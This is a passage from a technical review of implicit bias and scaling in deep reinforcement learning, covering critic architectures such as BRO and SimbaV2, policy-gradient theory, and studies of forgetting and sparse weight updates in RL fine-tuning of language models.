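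There is only weak evidence of double descent in deep reinforcement learning. In *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025) report preliminary signs of it during actor-critic training. The later improvement coincided with a sustained fall in the randomness of the policy's actions, and they infer that training had reached flatter minima. But a policy also becomes less random as it grows more confident, so they would need to measure curvature to support that inference. The absence of a peak would also be weak evidence against double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that scaling studies of language models and vision transformers generally show no peak, possibly because of early stopping and similar practices.

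### Larger critics with layer normalisation

The most extensive experiments on size concern the critic, the value network of an actor-critic agent. Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) trained over 15,000 agents while developing BRO (*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*), a variant of SAC. BRO's critic uses residual blocks, which add their output to their input, and layer normalisation after every hidden layer. BRO also uses weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and periodic resets.

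The BRO study varied the critic's size from 0.55 to 26 million weights and the number of updates per environment step from 1 to 15. Performance rose with size up to about 5 million weights and then levelled off. A 26-million-weight critic with one update per step beat a small critic with 15 updates per step, and took about a third of the time. With a plain network in the same algorithm, performance could fall beyond a certain size. The table compares three critics, all trained with BRO, on tasks of controlling a simulated dog. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch its input.

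| Critic | Final return | Gradient norm | Mean Q-value | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO's network | 763.5 | 35.5 | 58 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 73.5 | 88 | 154 | 43,100 |
| Plain network | 167 | 96,100 | 120,000 | 60,300,000 |

The rewards in these tasks are at most 1 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so true values should be about 100 or less. The plain critic failed to fit its targets at all, rather than fitting them well and generalising badly. A few diverged runs could dominate such averages, and the spectral critic had a huge TD error despite moderate gradients, so one measurement does not identify the cause. Nauman and colleagues also warn against looking for a single cause.

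Layer normalisation accounts for much of the difference between architectures. A five-layer network with layer normalisation but no residual connections performed about as well as BRO's network on average over ten tasks, though not on the dog tasks. Architecture alone was not enough, since even the best network reached only about 25% of the maximum score in standard SAC, compared with more than 90% in BRO. Removing weight decay mattered less than shrinking the critic, reducing updates to one per step or restoring SAC's pessimistic targets, which use the lower of two critics' estimates.

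Three of the other additions (smaller batches, optimistic exploration and predicting a distribution of returns) helped critics with 1 and 5 million weights but not those with 26 million. The largest critic also performed nearly as well without resets as BRO did with them. Once layer normalisation has made training stable, a larger critic can apparently replace some of the other additions, which is closer to what happens in supervised learning.

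### Simplicity bias before training

A different explanation is that some architectures favour simple functions. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) combines three components: standardising each input with its running mean and variance, residual blocks that leave a linear path from input to output, and layer normalisation. When SAC's networks were enlarged from 0.1 million to 17 million weights on three humanoid tasks, returns fell with plain networks and rose with SimBa.

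Their simplicity score is computed as follows:

1. Draw 100 sets of random initial weights for an architecture.
2. Evaluate each network on a 300-by-300 grid of two-dimensional inputs between −100 and 100.
3. Treat the outputs as an image and break it into Fourier components.
4. Compute the average frequency, weighted by the size of each component, and average its inverse over the 100 networks.

In symbols, with $a_k$ for the size of the component at frequency $k$,

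$$c(f)=\frac{\sum_k k\,a_k}{\sum_k a_k},\qquad \text{score}=\mathbb{E}\big[1/c(f)\big].$$

Suppose a network's output has a component of size 3 at frequency 1 and one of size 1 at frequency 5. Its average frequency is 2, so it contributes 0.5 to the average. If both components had size 1, the average frequency would be 3 and the contribution 0.33.

This procedure uses no rewards, loss or gradients, so an architecture gets the same score whether it is trained with TD, the residual gradient or supervised regression. The score therefore measures a bias built into the architecture and its initial weights, not the implicit bias of gradient training. Lee and colleagues use it instead of measuring trained functions, citing evidence that complexity at initialisation correlates with complexity after training. That evidence does not show that the correlation holds under bootstrapping. Early TD targets,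 for instance, may push a network towards rapidly varying functions.

Simplicity score correlated moderately with return (0.54) across 12 architectures with about 4.5 million weights each. The correlation rose to 0.79 among architectures that standardise their inputs. Eight of the 12 are partial versions of SimBa, so they are far from independent. Removing input standardisation raised the simplicity score but lowered returns considerably. Lee and colleagues suggest that the score does not capture the benefit of standardisation because it is computed on a uniform grid of inputs, and real observations are not uniform.

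Adding layer normalisation alone to the plain network raised its average return on the hard control tasks by 150 points, residual connections alone by 50, and all the components together by 550. Plain networks also had more dormant neurons and larger features than SimBa networks. The components that make an untrained function simpler therefore also lead to fewer dormant neurons and smaller features in training, and these experiments do not show which effect produced the higher returns.

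### Fixing the size of the weights

SimBa's weights can still grow, which changes the effective step size of layers followed by normalisation. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) introduces its successor, SimbaV2, which prevents this growth by rescaling the weight vectors to unit length after every update. SimbaV2 also rescales features to unit length, and it needs no weight decay. It scales rewards to a standard size and replaces the squared error with a loss on a predicted distribution of returns.

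During training with SimBa, the effective step size rose in the critic's early layers and fell in its output layers, whereas with SimbaV2 it stayed stable in both. Widening the critic from 0.3 to 17.8 million weights improved the performance of both architectures on one set of hard tasks. On five humanoid tasks, the two were comparable at the smallest size, but SimBa levelled off as the critic grew while SimbaV2 continued to improve.

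More updates on the same data also raised SimbaV2's average score over 57 tasks, from 0.848 with one update per step to 0.892 with two and 0.911 with eight. Resets slightly reduced its performance. A version that kept the new loss and reward scaling but dropped the unit-length constraints did not benefit from more updates, so the constraints were necessary for this improvement.

Changing the other components also lowered the score at two updates per step, from 0.892 to 0.846 with the squared error, to 0.852 with unscaled rewards, and to 0.809 without projecting the inputs onto a sphere. These figures come from three runs per task and their 95% intervals are about ±0.04 to ±0.06, so only the last difference is reasonably clear.

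SimbaV2's results favour an explanation based on optimisation. Its constraints on weight size rule out relatively few functions, because a normalised network's predictions depend little on the size of its weights and SimbaV2's learned scaling factors restore some of the lost freedom. But the constraints strongly affect how far each update moves the network. If excess capacity were the main problem, it would be surprising for them to help so much.

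The two SimBa papers report conflicting results on how much the original architecture needs resets. In the 2024 paper, performance without resets improved steadily from 2 to 16 updates per step. In the 2025 comparison, SimBa without resets stopped improving beyond 2 updates per step on one group of tasks and beyond 1 on the other. How much a critic benefits from extra training may therefore depend on details that neither paper isolates.

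### Classification losses

Changing the loss can help even when the network stays the same. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) divides the range of values into bins. The network predicts a probability for each bin, as C51 does, and its value estimate is the probability-weighted average of the bin centres. The paper's best method, HL-Gauss, spreads each target over nearby bins with a normal distribution and trains with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. With bins of width 1 and a standard deviation of 0.75, a target of 2 puts about 50% of the probability in the bin centred at 2, 23% in each neighbouring bin and 2% in the next bin on each side.

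On variants of the Atari game Asteroids, agents trained with squared error earned significantly lower returns as their networks grew towards 44 million weights. With HL-Gauss, returns improved slightly as networks grew beyond 18 layers. When a single network learned 40 games from stored data, performance with squared error typically levelled off beyond 34 layers, while HL-Gauss benefited from networks of up to 80 million weights. Farebrother and colleagues also added capacity through a mixture of experts, which combines several copies of one layer. Both losses then scaled similarly, with HL-Gauss about 30% better throughout, so the benefit of extra size does not always depend on the loss.

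Several controls narrow down the reason for the gains. A network that predicted bin probabilities but trained on the squared error of their average did no better than an ordinary one. Like HL-Gauss, this network has bounded values and output gradients, so boundedness alone does not explain the gains. HL-Gauss lost its advantage in online Atari when the environment was deterministic, which suggests it helps with noisy targets. In offline training, most of the advantage vanished when SARSA replaced Q-learning.

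Farebrother and colleagues take the SARSA result as evidence that classification helps with changing targets. But SARSA also removes out-of-sample actions, so the comparison changes two things. In a separate image experiment, networks trained with classification losses did keep more plasticity as the targets grew.

Using a classification loss does not make the maximum-margin theorem apply either. HL-Gauss targets give every bin some probability, so the loss is minimised at finite outputs and the weights need not grow without bound. The loss also does not always help. When Nauman and colleagues tried HL-Gauss and another categorical loss in BRO, both made training unstable and many runs failed to finish.

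### Larger critics produce better targets

Scaling studies normally measure returns, which depend on exploration and the quality of the policy as well as the accuracy of the critic. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) also measured TD error on transitions kept out of training. The study trained BRO and SimbaV2 critics with hidden layers of 256 to 4,096 units on batches of 4 to 4,096 transitions. On a humanoid crawling task, wider critics had lower TD errors on both training and held-out transitions, with no clear sign of ordinary overfitting.

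In small critics, however, larger batches reduced training error but often left held-out error unchanged or increased it. Fu and colleagues call this TD-overfitting and attribute it to poor targets. A narrow network cannot easily adjust one value without disturbing others, so an accurate step towards the current targets can make the next targets worse. Wider critics could use larger batches before TD-overfitting appeared.

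To separate the effects of capacity and target quality, they trained a passive critic alongside the main one. It learned from the main critic's targets but never influenced them. Passive critics of any width had higher held-out errors when the main critic was narrow. Widening the main critic reduced this error much more than widening the passive one, so extra capacity helped mainly by improving the targets.

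This result also suggests that the large critics did not depend on the gradient noise of small batches to generalise, since bigger batches helped them up to a point. However, all these critics were strongly regularised, so the experiment does not show whether large networks without this regularisation would generalise as well.

*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) identifies batch size, step size and updates per step as the most important settings and finds predictable relationships between them. If a comparison enlarges the network but keeps these settings fixed, the larger network may therefore do worse only because the settings suit the smaller one. *TQL* found that larger transformer value networks became useful once its method prevented their attention from collapsing. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* considers overfitting and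 instability unsolved even with BRO and SimBa. It also cites evidence that randomly removing connections before training helps large networks by reducing plasticity loss and conflicts between gradients.

### Separating implicit bias from unstable optimisation

Plain value networks do not scale as reliably as supervised ones. This could be because the implicit bias is weak or harmful, or because training is too unstable for any such bias to matter. The evidence on network size favours instability, because the plain critics in BRO had enormous TD errors and the constraints in SimbaV2 mainly control the size of updates. The success of a regulariser, such as the DR3 penalty, often fits both explanations.

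A passive critic could help separate the two. Researchers would record the targets of a stable, well-regularised critic on a fixed dataset, then train new networks of several widths on exactly these targets, with and without regularisation. They would tune the step size for each network and compare the networks at the same low training error. They would mainly measure error at held-out states and out-of-sample actions against true values, which a simulator can supply. Held-out TD error would not be enough, because a consistent but wrong value function can also have low TD error.

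Each network would then train again on the same data, this time computing its own targets. The policy under evaluation would stay fixed, so that differences in exploration could not affect the result. If the unregularised networks perform worse in at least one stage, the pattern of failure indicates the cause:

| With recorded targets | With its own targets | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the targets, but held-out values are worse | Values are also worse | The implicit bias is too weak even for regression |
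| Held-out values are equally good | Low training TD error, but values are worse | Bootstrapping leads to a poor solution |
| Held-out values are equally good | TD error stays high or grows | Training is unstable |

Layer normalisation complicates the comparison because it changes both the architecture's inductive bias at initialisation and the optimisation. Constraining the weights of an already normalised network is a cleaner test. Researchers could also train a network with the constraint, remove the constraint once the network reaches a good solution, and continue training with very small steps. If the value estimates then became less accurate while the training TD error stayed low, instability would be an unlikely explanation, since self-excitation would raise that error.

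## The implicit bias of policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods follow a true gradient and need no bootstrapped target, but they still learn from data that their own changing policy collects. Bootstrapping alone therefore cannot explain the difficulties they share with value learning, such as the loss of plasticity seen in PPO. The comparison is clearest for methods without a learned critic, since actor-critic methods usually train their critic with TD, which bootstraps.

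### Controlling a linear system from a few starting states

Linear quadratic control is the closest counterpart to overparameterised linear regression. A state vector changes according to $x_{h+1} = Ax_h + Bu_h$, and a linear controller sets $u_h = Kx_h$. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, study a version in which control costs nothing, $B$ is invertible, and the aim is to keep the state close to zero for $H$ steps. The training cost averages over a set $S$ of starting states:

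$$J(K) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x_0\in S}\ \sum_{h=0}^{H}\big\|(A+BK)^h x_0\big\|^2 .$$

A controller is optimal on the training set exactly when it sends every training initial state $x_0$ to zero in one step, so that $(A+BK)x_0 = 0$. If these initial states do not span the state space, infinitely many controllers do this, and they can behave in any way on the directions perpendicular to all the training initial states.

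Each row of the policy gradient is a combination of the states that the system passes through during training, including those after the start, just as every gradient in regression is a combination of the training inputs. If $K$ begins at zero, policy gradient can therefore learn to control only the directions that the system visits. TD has a similar restriction, since its weights stay in the span of the features of states whose values it has updated.

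A system with two coordinates shows the effect. Let $B$ be the identity, let $A$ swap the coordinates, and train from the single start $(1,0)$ with $H=2$. Without control, the state moves to $(0,1)$ and back. The first gradient step, with step size $1/4$, gives

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5\\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A+K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This controller sends $(1,0)$ straight to zero, so the training cost is optimal and learning stops. From the unseen start $(0,1)$, the state goes to $(0.5, 0)$ and then to zero, which gives an excess cost of 0.25. The optimal controller with the smallest norm has $-1$ as its only nonzero entry. It lets $(0,1)$ move to $(1,0)$ first, which gives an excess cost of 1. Policy gradient therefore reaches a controller that has a larger norm (squared norm 1.25 instead of 1) but extrapolates better. Razin and colleagues prove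 more generally that, for systems that cycle through $D$ coordinates, the excess cost of the policy-gradient controller on unseen directions is at most $4(D-1)^2/(H+D)^2$ times the minimum-norm controller's, or 1% of it for $D=2$ and $H=18$.

If $A$ is the identity instead, the system never leaves the line through $(1,0)$. The learned controller then outputs zero at $(0,1)$, so the state stays there for the whole episode.

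The step size also affects the solution, unlike in linear regression. With infinitesimal steps, the swapping system ends with an entry of about 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the excess cost from $(0,1)$ is 0.57. The system passes near $(0,1)$ only while the controller still handles $(1,0)$ badly. As the controller improves, the trajectories shrink and the training signal about the second coordinate disappears. This happens without bootstrapping.

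For random systems, Razin and colleagues prove that a single policy-gradient step improves extrapolation on average. The guaranteed improvement is only about 0.01% for five dimensions and $H=2$, because the theorem requires very small steps. In simulations with five dimensions and $H=5$, fully trained controllers extrapolated substantially on random systems, though often less than on the cycling systems.

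Razin and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to swing a simulated pendulum upright and to hold a simulated quadcopter at a target position. An untrained network applies almost no control, so both systems at first fall into lower states. After training, the networks brought the systems close to the target from unseen starting states lower than those used in training. Doing well on the training states did not guarantee this. When the researchers added a term to the objective that rewarded failure on the unseen states, the resulting networks failed there but still did well on the training states. For the quadcopter, extrapolation depended on how far the new starting states were from the training ones.

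All these experiments differentiate through a known simulator. An agent that must estimate the gradient from sampled actions also reaches some states because its actions are random, and the theory does not cover this case.

### High-entropy policies in actor-critic

When learning depends on which states the policy visits, a policy that becomes deterministic too early can stop visiting states it still needs to learn from. Many actor-critic methods prevent this with random exploration or an entropy bonus. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) proves that a simple linear method can work without either, even when it learns from one uninterrupted trajectory.

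Their policy gives each action a score $p(s,a)$ that is linear in the state's features, and chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{p(s,a)}$. A TD critic estimates the Q-function of the current policy, and the actor adds the estimate to its scores:

$$p_{i+1}(s,a) = p_i(s,a) + \eta\,\hat Q_i(s,a).$$

When the policy has a separate score for every state and action, this is the natural policy gradient, which corrects the ordinary gradient for how strongly each weight changes the action probabilities.

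Let $\bar\pi$ be the optimal policy with the highest entropy, which chooses uniformly among the optimal actions in each state. The theorem measures the distance to it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, averaged over the states that $\bar\pi$ visits. With $k$ actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and suitable step sizes, the following holds with high probability at every step of training:

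$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi_i) + \eta(1-\gamma)\sum_{j<i}\big(V^{\bar\pi}(s)-V^{\pi_j}(s)\big) \ \le\ \ln k + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The sum is never negative, so the divergence alone stays below the right-hand side, which does not grow with training time. For an arbitrary policy, the divergence can be infinite. The proof is by induction. A policy close to $\bar\pi$ keeps visiting all the states, which makes the critic accurate, and an accurate critic keeps the next policy close to $\bar\pi$.

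Hu and colleagues call this a "weak" implicit bias because it bounds the distance to $\bar\pi$ without showing that training converges to it. The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and four actions, it is about 101, so in a state with two optimal actions, the probability of one could fall to about $10^{-89}$ without violating it. The stronger claim that training converges to $\bar\pi$ may well be false. Two actions that are equally good under the final policy can have different values while the policy is still poor, and nothing later removes the resulting difference in their scores.

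The guarantee also requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{16}$ samples for an error of $\varepsilon$, so halving the error multiplies the number of samples by 65,536. It assumes that rewards and average next states are linear in the features, which makes the critic's fixed point equal to the true Q-function. The theorem therefore shows how self-generated data can stay varied, but its assumptions exclude the errors that bootstrapping causes in an imperfect critic.

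### Complexity and regret in singular learning theory

The two theories so far concern linear policies. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) allows neural networks but replaces gradient training with an idealised Bayesian learner. It builds on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings produce the same function.

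Let the regret $G(w)$ be the difference between the best achievable expected return and the return of the policy with weights $w$. Near a local minimum $w^*$, consider the volume of weights whose regret exceeds $G(w^*)$ by less than $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this volume behaves like

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log \tfrac1\varepsilon\big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and $m$ is a whole number that matters less. If the regret is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the region is a disc and $\lambda = 1$. If the regret is $w_1^2$, so that the second weight has no effect, $\lambda = 1/2$. A low coefficient means many nearby weights are almost as good, and such a solution counts as simpler in this theory. Multiplying the regret by 100 or rescaling the weights changes the sharpness but not $\lambda$, so the rescaling objection to sharpness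 does not apply to $\lambda$.

The Bayesian learner starts from a prior $\phi(w)$ and reweights it by estimated regret:

$$p(w\mid D_n)\ \propto\ \phi(w)\,e^{-nG_n(w)},\qquad G_n(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \rho_i(w)\,g(\tau_i).$$

Here $g(\tau_i)$ is how far the return of the $i$-th recorded trajectory $\tau_i$ falls short of the best expected return from the same start. The factor $\rho_i(w)$ is the probability of that trajectory under weights $w$, divided by its probability under the policy that collected it. This factor corrects for the difference between the two policies, so the data may come from any sequence of policies. Elliott and colleagues prove that the probability of a small region $U$ around a local minimum $w_0$ is proportional to $e^{-F_n(U)}$, where

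$$F_n(U) = n\,G_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n + \text{smaller terms}.$$

The weight on regret grows in proportion to $n$, while the weight on complexity grows only in proportion to $\log n$. With few trajectories, a simple policy with higher regret can therefore be more probable than a complex policy with lower regret. The order reverses when $n/\log n$ equals the difference in $\lambda$ divided by the difference in regret. If the two values of $\lambda$ are 10 and 30 and the regrets differ by 0.1, this happens at about 1,460 trajectories.

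The main assumption is that no possible trajectory has a higher return than the best expected return from its starting state. Deterministic environments satisfy this if the network can represent an optimal policy, but most random environments do not, because a lucky trajectory can exceed the best expected return. At local minima that are not globally optimal, the theorem needs a further condition on the variance of the regret estimates.

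To see whether ordinary training follows the same pattern, Elliott and colleagues trained a convolutional network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. They used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method without a critic. In the main setting, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the other 60%. The policy went through three long stages with quick transitions between them. At each transition, the regret fell sharply while the estimated coefficient rose.

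| Stage | Behaviour | Mean coefficient, 25 networks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

An agent whose training stopped in the second stage would have looked competent when the cheese was in the corner but often missed it elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues connect this to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training. The stages depend on the setting, and the researchers chose this one because it most often produced two transitions. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.98, networks went directly from the first stage to the third.

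A Bayesian posterior covers all of weight space at once, and its probability concentrates in the regions with the best balance of regret and volume. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point. It can remain on a plateau because the gradient there is small, even if the posterior would already have shifted to another region. Deep linear networks trained by gradient descent learn large singular values before small ones, so they progress from simple to complex functions with no posterior involved. Rising complexity and falling regret are therefore consistent with both the Bayesian account and one based on gradient dynamics. Elliott and colleagues say the relation between the posterior and SGD is still an open problem, and they do not compare the predicted sample sizes with the times of the observed transitions.

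The transitions also trade return against simplicity, whereas implicit bias concerns solutions that are equally good. The third stage itself provides better evidence for an implicit bias, because the coefficient slowly declined in every run while the policy and its regret hardly changed. This decline resembles the drift under label noise in supervised learning, which also begins once the error is low.

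### RL's Razor

Fine-tuning a language model on a new task may cause it to lose some of the abilities it already has. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that among the many policies that solve the new task, reinforcement learning reaches one close to the original model in KL divergence. This is an implicit bias in the same sense as gradient descent's bias towards the solution nearest its starting point in linear regression, except that distance is measured between output distributions instead of weights.

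"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model for picking up a can. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Dozens of models were trained with each method, using different training settings. At the same performance on the new task, the GRPO models lost almost no performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised models lost a good deal, most clearly after training on maths.

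In an experiment small enough to train to convergence, a network first learned to classify clothing images and to say whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, where any even digit counts as a correct answer for an even image. The network was then trained further on the digits alone and tested for how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic function of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence of the new model from the original on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. Measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%, and changes in the hidden activations explained 52% to 55%. For the language models, a quadratic function of the same divergence explained 71%.

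Shenfeld and colleagues also constructed the fully correct labels closest to the original model's outputs. Supervised training on these labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. Retaining old abilities therefore depends on the distribution the model ends up with, which supervised learning can also reach with the right labels.

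Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could produce this closeness. It trains on outputs sampled from the current model (on-policy), and it lowers the probability of wrong outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives on the chemistry task to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Objective | Outputs come from | Uses wrong answers | Result |
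|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Yes | Small KL, little forgetting |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | The current model | No | Similar to GRPO |
| SimPO | Outside sources | Yes | Similar to supervised fine-tuning |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Outside sources | No | Large KL, more forgetting |

This is good evidence that on-policy data matter more than negative examples, and it contradicts an earlier explanation by Lai and others. But it comes from a single task, and SimPO also uses a different loss function from the other three.

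### Does policy gradient find the closest policy?

The theoretical argument starts from rejection sampling. Suppose the original model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers a total of 0.6. Discarding the wrong answers leaves a distribution of 0.75 and 0.25. Of all distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ from the original model, $\ln(1/0.4) = 0.92$. A model fitted to labels that always give the rarer answer would have a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues view policy gradient as alternating between this kind of reweighting and a projection onto the policies the model can represent. Under regularity conditions, this procedure converges to the fully correct policy closest to the original model.

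Ordinary gradient steps need not do this, even in the example above. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, write out how the score $z_y$ of an output $y$ changes under exact policy gradient when each output has its own score:

$$\dot z_y = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big),$$

where $V$ is the current expected reward. The factor $\pi(y)$ makes likely outputs grow faster. For two correct answers, it follows that $e^{-z_1}-e^{-z_2}$ stays constant throughout training. As the wrong answers disappear, $z_1$ grows without limit and $z_2$ stays finite, so all the probability goes to the answer that began at 0.3. The final divergence is $\ln(1/0.3)=1.20$. That is closer than the rare-answer labels, but it is not the minimum. The natural policy gradient, which removes the factor $\pi(y)$, keeps the ratio of three to one and does reach the minimum. So a bias towards outputs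 that were already likely is better supported than exact minimisation of KL. It also fits the loss of variety that sharpness-aware versions of GRPO try to limit.

The same factor can hold training back. Shang and colleagues prove that policy gradient can stall for an arbitrarily long time near outputs with a mediocre reward. Suppose an output with reward 0.5 has probability 0.1, one with reward 1 has probability 0.001, and all others have reward 0. The score of the mediocre output initially grows 47 times as fast as that of the best one. They also show that wrong rewards for very unlikely outputs hardly affect training over a limited time, even when the gradient is computed exactly rather than estimated from samples. Staying close to the starting model preserves old abilities, but it can also keep the model from learning good answers that it rarely gave at the start.

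A second gap between theory and experiment is that the theorem is about minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, while the forgetting law uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which is infinite for any policy that never gives a wrong answer the original model could give. In the digit experiment the two measures predicted forgetting almost equally well, at 93% and 96%. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism by which divergence on the new task would damage performance on old ones.

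### Challenges to the forgetting result

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that GRPO causes less forgetting and a smaller KL shift than supervised fine-tuning. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) discusses both works in a section titled "Implicit Regularization". Across all the paper's models, methods and datasets, however, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, so a linear relation explains about 27% of the variation. A larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Noise may partly explain the weak correlation, since each KL estimate used 100 examples.

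A more direct challenge came in July 2026. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier tests were too easy, because some used datasets that predated the model by years and may have been in its pretraining data, and others covered only one kind of task. They trained vision-language models on a sequence of five newer tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With standard reinforcement learning, the models forgot earlier tasks severely. Adding GRPO's usual KL penalty did not prevent this, and it slowed learning on the new tasks.

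Their explanation is that the penalty measures KL on the wrong data. If $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $\bar D$ the average KL per token on the old task, they prove that

$$\text{loss of reward on the old task}\ \le\ B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}\,.$$

Divergence on the new task can stand in for $\bar D$ only if the two tasks have similar inputs. For answers of 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, the inequality guarantees a loss below 0.1 only if the average divergence is at most 0.00002 per token, which is a strict condition. A larger divergence may not cause forgetting, because the inequality gives only an upper bound. Luo and colleagues use the inequality to motivate a penalty on further changes to the weights that changed most during earlier tasks. The penalty reduced forgetting at three model sizes.

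The results are compatible if on-policy training causes less forgetting than supervised training but still causes some. Shenfeld and colleagues mostly added one task to a model and tested general abilities from pretraining. Luo and colleagues tested skills the model had only recently acquired, after several further rounds of training. Their result rules out the stronger claim that reinforcement learning is inherently safe from forgetting.

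### How little the outputs change

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, examined the closeness token by token in four pairs of models, each an original model and an RL-trained version of it. They went through the original model's answers and checked which token the trained version would have preferred at each position. The preference differed at about 1% to 4% of positions. In nearly all of these, the new choice was among the original model's top five, and on average it ranked second. The original model was also far less certain at these positions, where its entropy was 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere.

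They then generated answers with the original model, replacing its token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, but with deterministic decoding that is practically guaranteed, because replacing every differing token recreates the trained model's answer. Replacing tokens only where the original model was uncertain is a more informative test, because it doesn't rely on knowing where the two models differ. This matched the trained model in one of the four pairs and improved considerably on the original in the others.

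Akgül and colleagues also reached similar maths scores without reinforcement learning, by training on a few hundred of the original model's own answers and changing only the uncertain positions. This is evidence against repeated on-policy updates having a special role. If the original model already produces correct answers reasonably often, other methods that learn from its own outputs can also find a nearby solution.

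### Sparse weight changes and the optimiser

Small changes in a model's outputs do not imply small changes in its weights. Mukherjee and others had reported that reinforcement learning alters only about 5% to 20% of a language model's weights, while supervised fine-tuning alters most of them. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this sparsity to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. In this format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so rounding removes much smaller updates. When they repeated the training in 32-bit precision, the sparsity vanished and performance was identical. The weight changes also had full rank under every algorithm they tried.

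The optimiser makes a large difference even when the number format is the same. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems using GRPO with four different optimisers in *Do We Need Adam?*. AdamW, the standard choice, combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight. Plain SGD uses neither, and RMSProp uses only the separate step sizes. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks for Qwen3-8B, with answers of up to 8,000 tokens.

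| Optimiser | Mean score | Share of weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 69.5 | 8.7% |
| RMSProp | 71.1 | 13.5% |
| SGD | 70.0 | 0.01% |
| SGD with momentum | 67.3 | 0.01% |

SGD matched AdamW's performance while changing hundreds of times fewer weights, and the effective rank of its changes was about 30% as high. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that AdamW's use of a separate step size for each weight enlarges the updates of weights with small gradients, so fewer are lost to rounding. The table supports this, since both optimisers with separate step sizes changed many weights and both without them changed very few. In supervised learning, by contrast, SGD usually trains transformers poorly. One reason may be that gradient sizes varied about 22 times as much between weights in supervised fine-tuning as in reinforcement learning, which leaves more variation for separate step sizes to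 correct.

Different optimisers therefore reach very different weights with similar rewards, much as mirror descent and gradient descent reach different exact solutions in linear regression. It is unclear whether the models also behave differently outside the benchmarks. Mukherjee and colleagues propose that sparse updates help explain why reinforcement learning forgets less, but they did not measure forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues' 32-bit runs suggest the sparsity is not needed for good performance on the new task.

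PPO trains both a policy and a critic, so the two can be compared within one algorithm. In the 8-billion-parameter model, AdamW changed about 12% of the policy's weights and 61% of the critic's, while SGD changed 0.08% and 8%. Training the critic turns a language model into a predictor of rewards, which is a bigger change than adjusting the probabilities of answers the model can already produce, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of bootstrapping on the weights.

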